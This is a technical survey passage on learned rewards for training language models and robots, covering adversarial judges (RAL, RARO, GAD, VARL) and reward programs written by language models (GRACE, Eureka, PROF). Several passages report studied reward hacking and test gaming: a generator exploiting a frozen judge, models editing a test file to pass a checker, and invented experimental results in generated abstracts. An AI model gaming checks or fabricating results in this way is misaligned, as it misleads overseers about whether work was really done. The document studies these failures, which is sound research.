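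The policy gradient uses one score for the whole answer, so it takes many samples to work out which choices mattered, whereas a gradient through the text would give a direction for every token. But with the policy gradient, the judge can be any source of scores. In one comparison, Bou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights they couldn't read or change.

### Three tasks with a hidden checker

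Bou and colleagues tested whether a judge could replace a checker on three tasks with exact answers, using the checker only for evaluation. The first task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The second, Countdown-Code, was to combine three or four numbers arithmetically to reach a target and write the expression into a Python file. The third was to work out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation. For example, ethanol is written as CCO in SMILES, and the correct answer is C2H6O.

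| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator size (parameters) | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 0.5% | 0.449 | 94.5% |
| Checker as reward (RLVR) | 93.8% | 0.858 | 67.9% |
| Judge score × checker | 92.5% | 0.854 | 77.6% |
| RAL, judge as large as generator | 86.1% | 0.718 | 77.3% |
| RAL, largest judge | 94.9% (4 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 81.6% (32 billion) |

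The Countdown-Code scores are average rewards, and a well-formed wrong answer earns 0.2, so a score of 0.878 means about 85% of answers were right. RAL's lead over RLVR is within the margin of error on the first two tasks but clear on the third.

That lead probably arose because a checker gives all wrong answers the same reward. If all eight attempts at a question fail, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, which happened often on the SMILES task because the generator's accuracy started low. The judge usually scores the eight wrong answers differently. Its scores also tracked how far off an answer was, more closely for larger judges, although nobody had given it a measure of error.

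Judge size mattered in all three tasks. On Countdown-Code, small judges stalled or got worse, the 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the RLVR score, and the 32-billion-parameter judge passed it after 4,000 training steps. Training length mattered too. In multiplication, the two larger judges nearly matched RLVR after 2,000 steps and closed the gap by 3,000. Bou and colleagues deliberately trained RAL for longer than the baselines and reported each run's best held-out score, so the table does not compare the methods at equal computation.

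Fine-tuning did badly at multiplication because the reference answers contain only the product, so the fine-tuned model had to state it without any intermediate steps. For molecular formulas, where intermediate steps seem to matter less, fine-tuning beat every other method by more than 12 points. When a model can learn the answer directly, fine-tuning works better than adversarial imitation and takes less compute.

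The judges received guidance beyond the reference samples, although the paper's title implies learning from samples alone. The instructions for the multiplication judge describe references as exact products. Those for Countdown-Code list the rules of a valid solution, and each submission comes with a note on whether the model altered the test file. Bou and colleagues also used a checker to filter the Countdown-Code references, which another language model had written. The judges therefore didn't have to infer the meaning of "correct" from examples, though they still had to learn to apply the descriptions they were given.

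### Writing abstracts

The other two tasks have no checker. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter generator always received the same instruction to write a plausible research abstract. All 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical, but the prompt did not mention biomedicine. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, nearly all generated abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

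For comparison, Bou and colleagues trained the generator against Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku's weights frozen. Haiku's prompt paired each generated abstract with a real one and stated that the real ones were biomedical. The generator's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Because Haiku was not updated, the generator could keep exploiting a weakness in its judgments. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the judge, however, because Haiku also gave all-or-nothing verdicts on pairs instead of a probability for each abstract.

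The second task was to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only its title. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the judge had 235 billion. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to pick out the generated one. The table shows how often they picked the wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if they were guessing.

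| Source of the generated abstract | Five language models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% | 55% |
| Generator before training | 4% or less | 44% |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The language models are a stricter test than the experts, who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD. The experts did only a little better than chance even against the untrained generator, and RAL's 55% has a margin of error of 9 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were only prompted, while RAL was trained on about 20,000 real abstracts. Fine-tuning is the fairer comparison because it used the same abstracts, and it scored 4%.

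Training on this task was unstable. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high. This is consistent with the generator repeatedly producing new kinds of abstracts that the judge misclassified at first and then learned to recognise.

### Four related methods

RARO, by Cai and colleagues, also needs only reference answers. One model both generates answers and judges them. As judge, it reasons about a reference answer and a generated answer side by side, then picks the one it thinks is the reference or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains it in both roles, with a partial reward for ties. Without the tie option, a judge facing two equally good answers has to guess, and its guesses add noise to the generator's reward. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 41.3% to 38.6%, and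 judging answers one at a time, as RAL does, lowered it to 36.9%.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL), which requires experts' written reasoning and uses it to train a judge that can score every token of reasoning. R-AIRL uses AIRL's log-odds reward but not its separation of goal from shaping. The judge's positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any generated reasoning that reaches the expert's answer. Its negative examples are generated reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with errors deliberately inserted.

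The resulting reward has uses beyond training. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. When the researchers inserted one error into a correct solution, the reward fell most within seven tokens of the error up to 86% of the time. But scoring every token made training fragile. On school arithmetic problems, one model reached 85.8% with a single score per solution and 38.4% with a score for every token.

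Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), by Ye and colleagues, trains a small model to imitate a stronger one whose internal probabilities are hidden. A judge learns from pairs of answers to score the stronger model's answer above the student's. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 in ratings by GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on the same teacher answers gave 50.6, and the teacher scored 51.7. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that GAD's reward depends on which student answers the judge trains against, and adds persistent comparisons to stabilise it.

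Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), by Damani and colleagues, keeps the checker and multiplies its score by the discriminator's output, D. A wrong answer earns no reward, and a correct one earns more if it resembles a human's. On bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR achieved. VARL made small edits, as human programmers do, whereas RLVR tended to rewrite the whole program.

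The judge also helped when the checker was flawed. In this version of Countdown-Code, the model could pass by editing the test file, and a tenth of the demonstrations did so. Models that trained on the checker after fine-tuning cheated more than 96% of the time, compared with 1% for VARL. Once cheating became common, it was probably a sign that an answer was generated, so the judge gave cheating answers lower scores.

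| Method | Supervision | What the judge scores | Result against verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAL | Reference answers | One answer | Level on two tasks, 14 points higher on one |
| RARO | Reference answers | Two answers side by side | 54.4% against 57.7% on Countdown; 57.5% against 66.2% on mathematics (7-billion model) |
| R-AIRL | Expert reasoning and answers | Tokens of the reasoning | 1 to 5 points lower in all nine settings |
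| GAD | A stronger model's answers | One answer, after training on pairs | No comparison |
| VARL | Reference answers and a checker | Chosen features of a correct answer | Similar accuracy on bug fixing, with smaller edits |

The last column isn't a ranking of the methods, because the models, tasks and training lengths differ. R-AIRL's figures also depend on something close to a checker, because when a problem has one right answer, comparing the generator's answer with the expert's is the same test that RLVR uses.

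GAD and RAL reach different conclusions about large judges. In GAD, a 3-billion-parameter student did slightly worse with a 7-billion-parameter judge than with a 3-billion-parameter one, and Ye and colleagues concluded that the judge and student should be balanced. RAL's gate may explain the difference, since it stops a large judge from getting too far ahead of the student. The tasks also differ, and a larger judge may help more with exact answers than with chat.

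### Surface cues

A judge can lower its loss by using any difference between the expert answers and the generator's, including length, layout and word choice. If it relies only on surface differences like these, the generator learns to imitate the look of a good answer.

Several experiments show this. When Damani and colleagues gave their judge complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Training became steadier when the judge read short descriptions of plot, characters and style instead. Fanconi and colleagues tested a judge trained only to distinguish expert reasoning from generated reasoning, without comparing final answers. The generator trained with it got 31% of school arithmetic problems right, compared with 56% when the judge's examples took the answers into account. The correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18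 in the first case and 0.47 in the second.

In GAD, when the judge was frozen before the student's reinforcement learning began, it became useless after about 300 steps, and by then the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Continuing to update the judge prevented this, but the student still did not closely match its teacher, even in length. On the main test set, the 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens per answer, while its teacher averaged 329.

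Bou and colleagues accept that judges start with surface cues, but argue that they can move beyond them. Once the generator matches the references in length and format, those features no longer separate the two sources, and the judge has to rely on deeper ones. RAL's results on exact answers support part of this argument, because changing the style of a wrong product doesn't make it correct. But a bare number or formula has little style, so these tasks show that a judge can learn correctness when it has few other cues, which is easier than moving past style in a long text.

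Damani and colleagues had reported the opposite result for exact answers. With the judge's score as the only reward, their models did not become more accurate at bug fixing or Countdown-Code. One difference is that they trained for a single pass through their data, about 170 steps for bug fixing and 120 for Countdown-Code, while RAL needed thousands. Their judges were also no larger than their generators, and their Countdown-Code judge read whole files, while RAL's read a one-line expression. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

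A judge may also rely more on surface features when answers are harder to check. RAL's judge replies in one token without any working, so it may be unable to compute a product and may rely on partial checks, such as the last digit or the rough size. Partial checks are enough if correct answers pass them more often than wrong ones. Checking an answer to the mathematics problems that Cai and colleagues used often means solving the problem. RARO stayed 7 to 10 points below RLVR on these problems at all three model sizes, even though its judge could reason. Bou and colleagues did not test RAL on such problems.

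A judge that assesses only resemblance to real text cannot detect invented results, as the grant abstracts show. Real proposals include preliminary results, so the trained generator includes them too. For one abstract, it had only a title to work from and invented mouse experiments in which a new treatment for kidney injury beat a leading drug candidate. All five language models and most of the experts mistook this abstract for the real one. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the generator and the judge, so that the judge could at least penalise claims that contradict them.

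RAL's experiments also leave out mistaken references, tasks with many steps and outside tools, and generators so capable that no stronger judge exists. They also don't test whether a finished judge could train a new generator, which was AIRL's reason for learning a reward. GAD's result with a judge that stopped learning is discouraging. R-AIRL's rewards did carry over to the easier task of choosing among 16 attempts by another model. Judges trained with other models, and often on other subjects, did better than random choice in all 18 combinations that Fanconi and colleagues tried. The model making the attempts was not training against the judges, so it could not learn to exploit their mistakes.

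## GRACE (2025): a reward written as code and found by evolutionary search

In October 2025, Sapora and colleagues released GRACE (Generating Rewards As Code), which produces the reward as a Python program that people can read. The classifiers and judges used since GAIL are all neural networks, and nobody can tell what they reward by reading their weights. In GRACE, a language model writes candidate programs from demonstrations, a classification loss scores them, and the model rewrites the better ones. This search uses no gradients, but training a policy on the resulting reward still does.

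### What a program gives up and gains

A suitable program for the two-state world is a single line that returns 1 if the state is B and 0 otherwise. If we replace B with A, the program rewards the opposite behaviour. Like a language model's answers, the program's text can change only in discrete steps, so the loss has no gradient with respect to that letter, the choice of functions to call or the order of the tests.

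Sapora and colleagues write that representing rewards as code prevents them from using gradient methods. This is true of a program's structure but too strong a claim about its constants. The 1 in the one-line program could be changed to 1.1, for example, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that number. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) starts from reward code written by a language model and keeps adjusting its numerical parameters while the robot trains. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe in *PROF* another method, R*, that evolves the structure of a reward and trains its parameters separately. In GRACE, the language model chooses both the structure and the constants.

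In exchange, people can read the reward, test it on any state and reuse parts of it in other tasks. Sapora and colleagues also argue that a reward is often much simpler to express than the policy that maximises it. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) cites work from 2022, before the current language models, that learned reward programs from examples.

GRACE's rewards can also use memory, because they are Python classes that store what has happened so far in an episode and reset when a new one begins. Suppose an agent has to open two doors in a particular order, and the state shows only which doors are open now. Once both are open, a reward computed from the current state alone is the same for either order, but a program that has recorded which door opened first can reward only the correct order.

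### Drafting, rewriting and training

GRACE needs expert trajectories and negative examples, which usually come from a random policy. In the first phase, a language model reads some of the demonstrations and writes a set of programs intended to give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to all others. Before writing the programs, the model can also pick out the states in which the expert has solved the task. GRACE then adds the demonstrations' other states to the negative examples.

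The second phase is the evolutionary search. The fitness of a program r is

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_negative[log(1 − D(s))], with D(s) = e^(r(s)) / (e^(r(s)) + π(a|s))

This is AIRL's classification objective, with a program in place of the network. Each generation has four steps:

1. Draw a parent from the current population. The probability of drawing r is e^(f(r)) divided by the sum of e^(f(r′)) over all programs r′ in the population.
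2. Show the language model the parent's source code, a sample of the states it misjudges and the reward it gave to each. Ask for a corrected program.
3. Repeat until there are as many new programs as old ones.
4. Score the new programs, and keep the best from the old and new sets together.

If three programs have fitnesses of −0.5, −1 and −2, they become parents 55%, 33% and 12% of the time, so the weaker programs still get some rewrites. Sapora and colleagues kept 20 programs and ran 100 generations, for a total of 2,000 rewrites. They report that recovering a reward took an average of about 2,000 model calls for each task in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

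GRACE's mutations are attempts at debugging, unlike the random mutations in a classic evolutionary algorithm. The model can also write a diagnostic function, and GRACE adds the function's output to the next prompt. In MuJoCo, the model used this to compare the distribution of each state variable between the expert data and the negative data.

In the third phase, GRACE trains a policy on the best program with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that, like TRPO, keeps each update small. The resulting trajectories join the negative examples, and the search resumes. This phase is the policy player's turn in the game, and it uses gradients, as in GAIL. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, makes the same point about related methods, in which the language model writes the reward but the result is still a set of trained weights.

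Adding the learner's trajectories can expose states that a program wrongly rewards. But these trajectories are labelled as negative examples, so the labels are wrong whenever the learner succeeds. Sapora and colleagues fed trajectories back ten times in MuJoCo. In their other two test domains, the search used only the initial data, so a learner's trajectories could not expose flaws in the reward.

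A reward program can separate the two sets of states and still be hard to learn from, for example if it rewards only success and gives the learner no sign of progress along the way. If training goes badly, GRACE gives the language model complete expert trajectories with the current reward at each step, and prompts it to write rewards that rise steadily. On a task with two doors to open, the agent got stuck with the first version of the reward but learned quickly with later versions. The problem can be detected without the true reward if the policy scores lower than the expert under the learned reward. If someone instead judges the policy by its success rate, the procedure uses information about the true reward.

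### Reading the rewards

One published program rewards a phone-using agent for setting a timer. It gives 0.2 for having the Timer tab open and up to 0.7 more for typing the right digits in the right order. For a 5-minute timer, the agent has to type 5, 0, 0, and its reward is 0.43 after the first digit, 0.67 after the second and 100 after the third. A reader can find two choices in the code that are easy to change. The program gives the full reward before the timer has started, which a comment mentions, and it assumes one minute if the instruction contains no duration.

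GRACE's published code for BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, shows several corrections to the reward. An early program counted the task as solved if the agent was next to the target object, or if the object was missing from the grid, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A later version required the object to be directly in front of the agent. Another rewrite corrected the number that stood for yellow and added boxes to the list of possible targets.

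The reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, shows that a program's comments can misdescribe its code. According to one comment, the program gives a bonus when the first state variable is negative, as it usually is for the expert. But the line below adds twice the smaller of zero and the variable, so a value of −1 subtracts 2 from the reward. Across all the lines that use this variable, −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and +1 lowers it by 2. The program therefore slightly favours the positive sign, which its comments associate with the learner.

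Policies trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards nevertheless scored within 5% of those trained on the true reward, probably because the program puts its largest weight on positive values of another variable, which is forward speed in the standard Hopper task. The program is a weighted sum of simple functions of the state, much like the rewards that Abbeel and Ng fitted. Once the language model has chosen these functions, a gradient method could tune the weights.

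When one reward had to cover many BabyAI tasks, the programs grew into a small library. The model wrote many new helper functions in the first ten generations, then mostly reused existing ones. For example, after it reorganised the code in generation 30, it made heavy use of a helper that summarises the goals.

### BabyAI: 8 demonstrations against 2,000

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 BabyAI levels, three of which they designed so that no language model could have seen them in public code. A scripted bot supplied optimal demonstrations. GRACE received 8 expert trajectories per task. GAIL received 2,000 because its success rate with only 8 was near zero on most tasks. Both used the same PPO implementation and policy architecture. The table shows success rates on some of the levels after 10 million steps, with PPO trained on the true reward for comparison.

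| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 trajectories | GRACE, 8 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door at a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
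| Sort two balls by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE can beat the true reward because the true reward is given only for success, while GRACE's programs also reward getting closer. On two of the new levels, even the true reward produced almost no success, so those results are weak evidence about the quality of the learned reward. On the third, the true reward reached 0.79 and GRACE only 0.35. One level is not enough to show that GRACE depends on having seen a task before, but the new levels give no evidence against it.

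Several differences besides the search favour GRACE in this comparison. Its programs read a grid of numbers that encode each object's type and colour, and the language model also gets a picture of the grid. GAIL's reward model was a vision-language model with about half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on pictures alone. GRACE's programs also receive the task instruction, and "go to the red ball" nearly states the reward. The language model also learned concepts such as doors, keys and colours in its earlier training. The source of the advantage may not matter to someone with only 8 demonstrations, but the experiment doesn't show how much the evolutionary search contributed, or how a small network trained on the same grid would have done.

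Both methods also had an easier problem than inferring a goal from a whole path. BabyAI episodes end on success, so Sapora and colleagues used only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example. The solved states were therefore already labelled, and the reward function only had to detect them.

### Accuracy and what it leaves out

Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE reached a fitness of 1.0 on all 20 levels. They explain that 1.0 means the program gives every expert state a higher reward than the negative states, so it measures ranking accuracy. It cannot be the fitness f in the formula, which is a sum of log probabilities and never exceeds zero.

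Unlike accuracy, f depends on the scale of the rewards and where zero lies, so programs that rank the states equally well can have very different values of f. Suppose every recorded action had probability ¼. A program that gives 100 to expert states and 0 to negative states ranks them perfectly, but D is 0.8 on the negative states, so f is log 0.2, or −1.61. A program that gives 2 and −2 ranks them equally well and has an f of −0.47.

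Average accuracy on held-out trajectories rose with the number of expert trajectories. With eight negative trajectories, Sapora and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.59 with one expert trajectory, 0.70 with two, 0.81 with four and 1.00 with eight. The number of negative trajectories mattered less. With eight expert trajectories, one negative trajectory was enough for an accuracy of 0.95.

High accuracy did not guarantee a good policy, as in the level with the matching door. One possible reason is poor shaping. Another is that the negative examples came from a randomly initialised agent, which rarely produces the near misses that would expose a mistake in the reward. In the two-door task, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order of the doors. When sorting balls, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both without checking where they landed. Sapora and colleagues say that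 one relevant negative example would fix such errors, as would treating the learner's own states as negative. The third phase is meant to collect those states, but they judged it unnecessary for BabyAI.

### MuJoCo and AndroidWorld

In MuJoCo the states are lists of continuous numbers, so a language model's knowledge of everyday concepts is less useful. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over five training runs.

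| Task | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 ± 54 | 2143 ± 80 | 2106 ± 76 | 1902 ± 183 | 2056 ± 92 | 2028 ± 82 |
| Walker | 2675 ± 292 | 2072 ± 576 | 2229 ± 600 | 790 ± 90 | 1982 ± 101 | 2108 ± 293 |
| Ant | 6239 ± 237 | 5707 ± 210 | 6085 ± 804 | 3871 ± 408 | 5521 ± 674 | 4308 ± 306 |
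| Humanoid | 6455 ± 302 | 5809 ± 106 | 5921 ± 301 | 4772 ± 251 | 6521 ± 337 | 6512 ± 291 |

GRACE beat GAIL with 10 trajectories on every task. Its leads over GAIL with 200 trajectories on Hopper, Walker and Ant are all smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. On Humanoid, GAIL with 200 trajectories did better by at least 600 points and matched the true reward, as did AIRL. Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE matches or outperforms the baselines on all tasks with less data, but the Humanoid results contradict this. They don't say how many demonstrations GRACE used in MuJoCo, so we can't tell from these results how much data it saves. The smaller Qwen model did about as well as GPT-4o, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model.

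These experiments use Brax, a differentiable simulator, and the Hopper reward is written in JAX, a library that can compute derivatives of numerical code. PPO doesn't use derivatives of the simulator or the reward, because it needs only sampled rewards, as in GAIL.

The third domain was the Clock app on an Android phone. GRACE had 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 each of starting and pausing the stopwatch, with a fifth of them used as test data. About 800 negative trajectories came from other apps. Accuracy again reached 1.0, but a program that only recognised the Clock app would reject most of the negatives. The harder negatives were states from the demonstrations that the language model had classified as unnecessary for the task, so the model supplied some of its own labels.

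Sapora and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on the three tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulator. Its success rate stayed between about 68% and 72% during training, both with GRACE's rewards and with the true one. GRACE's rewards did no obvious harm, but the experiment is a weak test because the model improved so little under either reward. The experiment also had no GAIL baseline.

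### Where code is the wrong form

The main limit that Sapora and colleagues acknowledge is high-dimensional input. They suspect that Humanoid was difficult because the language model has to interpret long lists of numbers as text. Images are harder still, because a reward for "navigate to the cat" needs a test for whether something is a cat, and nobody knows how to write that test as ordinary code. Programs can also fail abruptly when an assumption breaks, such as which number stands for a colour, whereas a network might only get somewhat worse. It is also unclear whether GRACE could use a very large set of demonstrations, as GAIL can.

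GRACE proposes two remedies. The program could call ready-made tools, such as object detectors, and apply its logic to their output. Or it could include a small neural network, trained on the demonstrations, for the part that is hard to write by hand. The second option would bring gradients back into learning the reward, with the language model designing the code around the network.

GRACE also has no transfer experiments like AIRL's. Sapora and colleagues chose AIRL's loss to get transferable rewards, but they did not change how an environment works after learning the reward. A short program that describes the goal seems likely to transfer well. It is less clear that the Hopper program would, because most of its terms describe typical values of the state variables, which could change with the robot's body.

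### Eureka and other rewards written by language models

GRACE grew out of work on writing rewards without IRL. The best-known example is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a system that gives GPT-4 a task description and the environment's source code and has it write 16 reward programs. The system trains a policy with PPO on each program that runs, and scores the policies with the true measure of success. GPT-4 then receives the best program and a summary of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 more. Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each for every task.

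Eureka therefore needs no demonstrations, but it needs a way to measure success. It differs from IRL because it starts with a measurable goal and looks for a reward that makes that goal easier to learn. GRACE's fitness compares a program's rewards on stored states, so GRACE can be used when someone can demonstrate success but nobody can measure it.

Eureka and GRACE also differ in how much policy training they need. A full Eureka search can train up to 400 policies for one task, and *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) estimates thousands of gradient updates for each call to the language model. GRACE can score 2,000 programs without training any policy, and trains one only when the search pauses. The weakness of GRACE's score is that, unlike Eureka's, it doesn't measure whether a policy can learn from the reward.

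Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and report that it outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of them, although their more detailed account describes its results on these 24 tasks as better than or about equal to the experts'. Two rounds of 16 programs did better than one round of 32. When GPT-4 received only the success scores, without the training summaries, the average normalised score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Some of the best programs were negatively correlated with the human rewards, which suggests that Eureka was not simply reproducing familiar designs.

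Researchers disagree about how readable such programs are. Ma and colleagues contrast Eureka's open code with the black-box rewards of IRL, while *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* criticises Eureka for lacking interpretability and compositional structure.

*Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) had already used demonstrations to check reward programs. A vision-language model is given the first image of a task and an image of the goal, divides the task into steps and writes a program to detect each one. Each program must detect its step in both expert trajectories and in only a small share of 100 random ones. If a program fails, the model tries again. This check is a pass-or-fail version of GRACE's fitness. People still had to assemble the pieces by hand.

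PROF, by Sun and colleagues, appeared a month after GRACE and works without access to the environment. It needs a task description, one expert trajectory and a large set of recordings of unknown quality. A good reward should give the expert at least as much as almost any recorded trajectory, and more than copies of the expert's trajectory with added noise. A reward program's score is the average of the share of recordings and the share of noisy copies that it ranks below the expert, with a small tolerance. The language model then compares the best and worst programs, explains the difference and rewrites the best one. Sun and colleagues call this explanation a text gradient, although it contains no derivatives.

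Policies trained on PROF's rewards scored a total of 724.8 on nine sets of recordings of simulated robots, compared with 713.3 for the strongest earlier method tested, which rewards similarity to the expert, and 692.4 for the true reward. Performance peaked after one round of rewriting on these tasks and after two on harder mazes, then declined. Sun and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which later programs do better on the search's score without being better rewards. GRACE could have the same problem, since its accuracy can be perfect even when the policy is poor.

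*R²E* (October 2026) assigns different roles to the language model, so that some rewrites explore new ideas and others make cautious improvements. It also keeps a pool of the best programs from all rounds. It leaves open when to stop the search and how to learn from programs that failed. GRACE fixes the number of generations in advance and shows the language model the mistakes of the program it is rewriting, but discards the programs that drop out of the population.

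## Why gradient methods are the default

GRACE finds its reward without gradients, then trains its policy with them. Most of the other methods since 2016 use gradients for both the reward and the policy, while the earliest methods used them for neither. The table compares the main cases.

| Method | Reward class | Reward update | Policy update | What must be differentiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
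| Ng and Russell (2000) | One number per state, or weighted features | Linear program | None, or a full solution each round | Nothing |
| Abbeel and Ng (2004) | Weighted features | Quadratic program or projection | Planner's best response | Nothing |
| MWAL (2007) | Weighted features, signs known | Multiplicative step | Planner's best response | Reward in its weights |
| Maximum entropy IRL (2008) | Weighted features | Gradient step on the likelihood | Exact calculation over all states | Reward in its weights |
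| GAIL (2016) | Neural classifier | Gradient step | Policy gradient step | Classifier and policy, each in its own weights |
| AIRL (2017) | Neural reward plus shaping | Gradient step | Policy gradient step | Reward and policy, each in its own weights |
| AdVIL (2021) | Neural test functions | Gradient step | Gradient through the test function | Both networks in their weights, and the test function in the action |
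| RAL (2026) | Language model judge | Gradient step | Policy gradient step | Judge and generator, each in its own weights |
| GRACE (2025) | Python programs | Rewriting and selection | Policy gradient step | Policy in its weights |

The last column never includes the environment. The transition probabilities don't depend on either player's weights, so they drop out of the policy gradient, and the reward player needs only the frequency with which each side visits each state. AdVIL sends a gradient from the test function into the policy's action, but it takes its states from recordings. These methods can therefore use a simulator written in any language, or a real robot.

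The methods of 2000 to 2008 relied on linear programs and planners because their problems were small enough to write out in full, which was an advantage. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of optimising a convex function. One uses only values and gradients at chosen points. The other, the interior-point method, also uses the problem's written structure and generally performs better wherever it applies. Syed's linear program, which was much faster than MWAL, fits this pattern. But a linear program needs a list of states and a reward that is linear in the unknowns, and neither is available with neural rewards and simulated robots.

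### Derivatives against scores

Suppose a loss depends on d weights. The simplest way to estimate its gradient from loss values alone is to evaluate the loss at a starting point, then again after slightly changing each weight in turn. Gasnikov and colleagues note that this takes d + 1 evaluations, whereas computing the exact gradient takes a fixed multiple of the computation needed for one evaluation, whatever d is.

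Backpropagation computes the gradient for all the weights in one backward pass by reusing work. A program that computes the loss is a chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, each with a known derivative. Backpropagation stores the intermediate results, then works backwards from the loss, applying the chain rule at every operation. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the full gradient usually takes about as much computation as 4 to 5 evaluations of the loss, plus the memory for the intermediate results.

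For a linear reward with 10 weights, computing the gradient by changing one weight at a time takes 11 evaluations, while backpropagation takes the equivalent of about 5, so the difference hardly matters. The gradient of the imitation gap is then the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's, which requires no further evaluations once we have both. For a network with a million weights, the numbers are 1,000,001 and about 5. If one evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, a single gradient takes 0.05 seconds by backpropagation and 2.8 hours by changing one weight at a time.

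A search can use fewer evaluations per step by changing all the weights at once in a random direction. Two evaluations give the slope along that direction, and averaging over many directions gives an estimate that points along the gradient. But each direction's estimate is very noisy because it measures only one direction out of d. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proved that such methods converge more slowly than stochastic gradient methods by a factor of up to √d. The error of both falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, so the random-direction methods can need d times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The paper's lower bounds show that no method that uses only scores can do much better on convex problems in general.

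According to *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026), measuring m directions at each step reduces the number of steps by a factor of m. Parallel computing therefore shortens the running time, but the total number of measurements stays about the same.

These bounds do not apply to GRACE because its language model uses more than scores. The model's input includes the program and the states the program gets wrong, and it can draw on prior knowledge of concepts such as doors. A search over a million unlabelled weights has no comparable information to guide it.

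### When the score is a trained policy

So far, each evaluation has meant a pass over stored data. If a reward is instead scored by the quality of the policy it produces, each evaluation requires a full training run. Estimating one gradient by changing one weight at a time would then take 11 training runs for a reward with 10 weights, and 1,000,001 for a network with a million weights.

Backpropagation doesn't solve this problem directly, because the gradient would have to pass through every update of the training run. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often cut such calculations short, which biases the gradient.

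The imitation gap has a way round, the envelope theorem that also gave GAIL its policy gradient. If the policy is already the best response to the current reward, we can hold it fixed when computing the slope. For any reward weight θ, the slope of the gap is

E_expert[∂r/∂θ] − E_learner[∂r/∂θ]

where both averages are over discounted visits. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, use the formula for maximum entropy policies, where it lets a method update the reward after one round of policy improvement instead of a complete training run. The formula is then only approximate, because the policy is not yet a best response.

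Other measures of a reward's quality have no such shortcut. For example, how fast a new learner trains on the reward depends on the whole training run.

### What linearity guarantees

Small gradient steps are also guaranteed to work when the reward is linear. Let gₖ be the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's in round k. The gap is w·gₖ, which is linear in the weights w. In each round, the reward player moves from wₖ to wₖ + ηgₖ, where η is the step size, and then to the nearest permitted weights.

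The standard way to judge such a player is by its regret, the difference between the total gap under the best fixed weights in hindsight and the total it actually achieved. To bound the regret, compare the distance to any fixed permitted w before and after one step:

‖wₖ₊₁ − w‖² ≤ ‖wₖ − w‖² − 2η gₖ·(w − wₖ) + η²‖gₖ‖²

The middle term contains the regret for that round. If we rearrange and add up K rounds, the intermediate distances cancel, which leaves

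Σ gₖ·(w − wₖ) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηKG²/2

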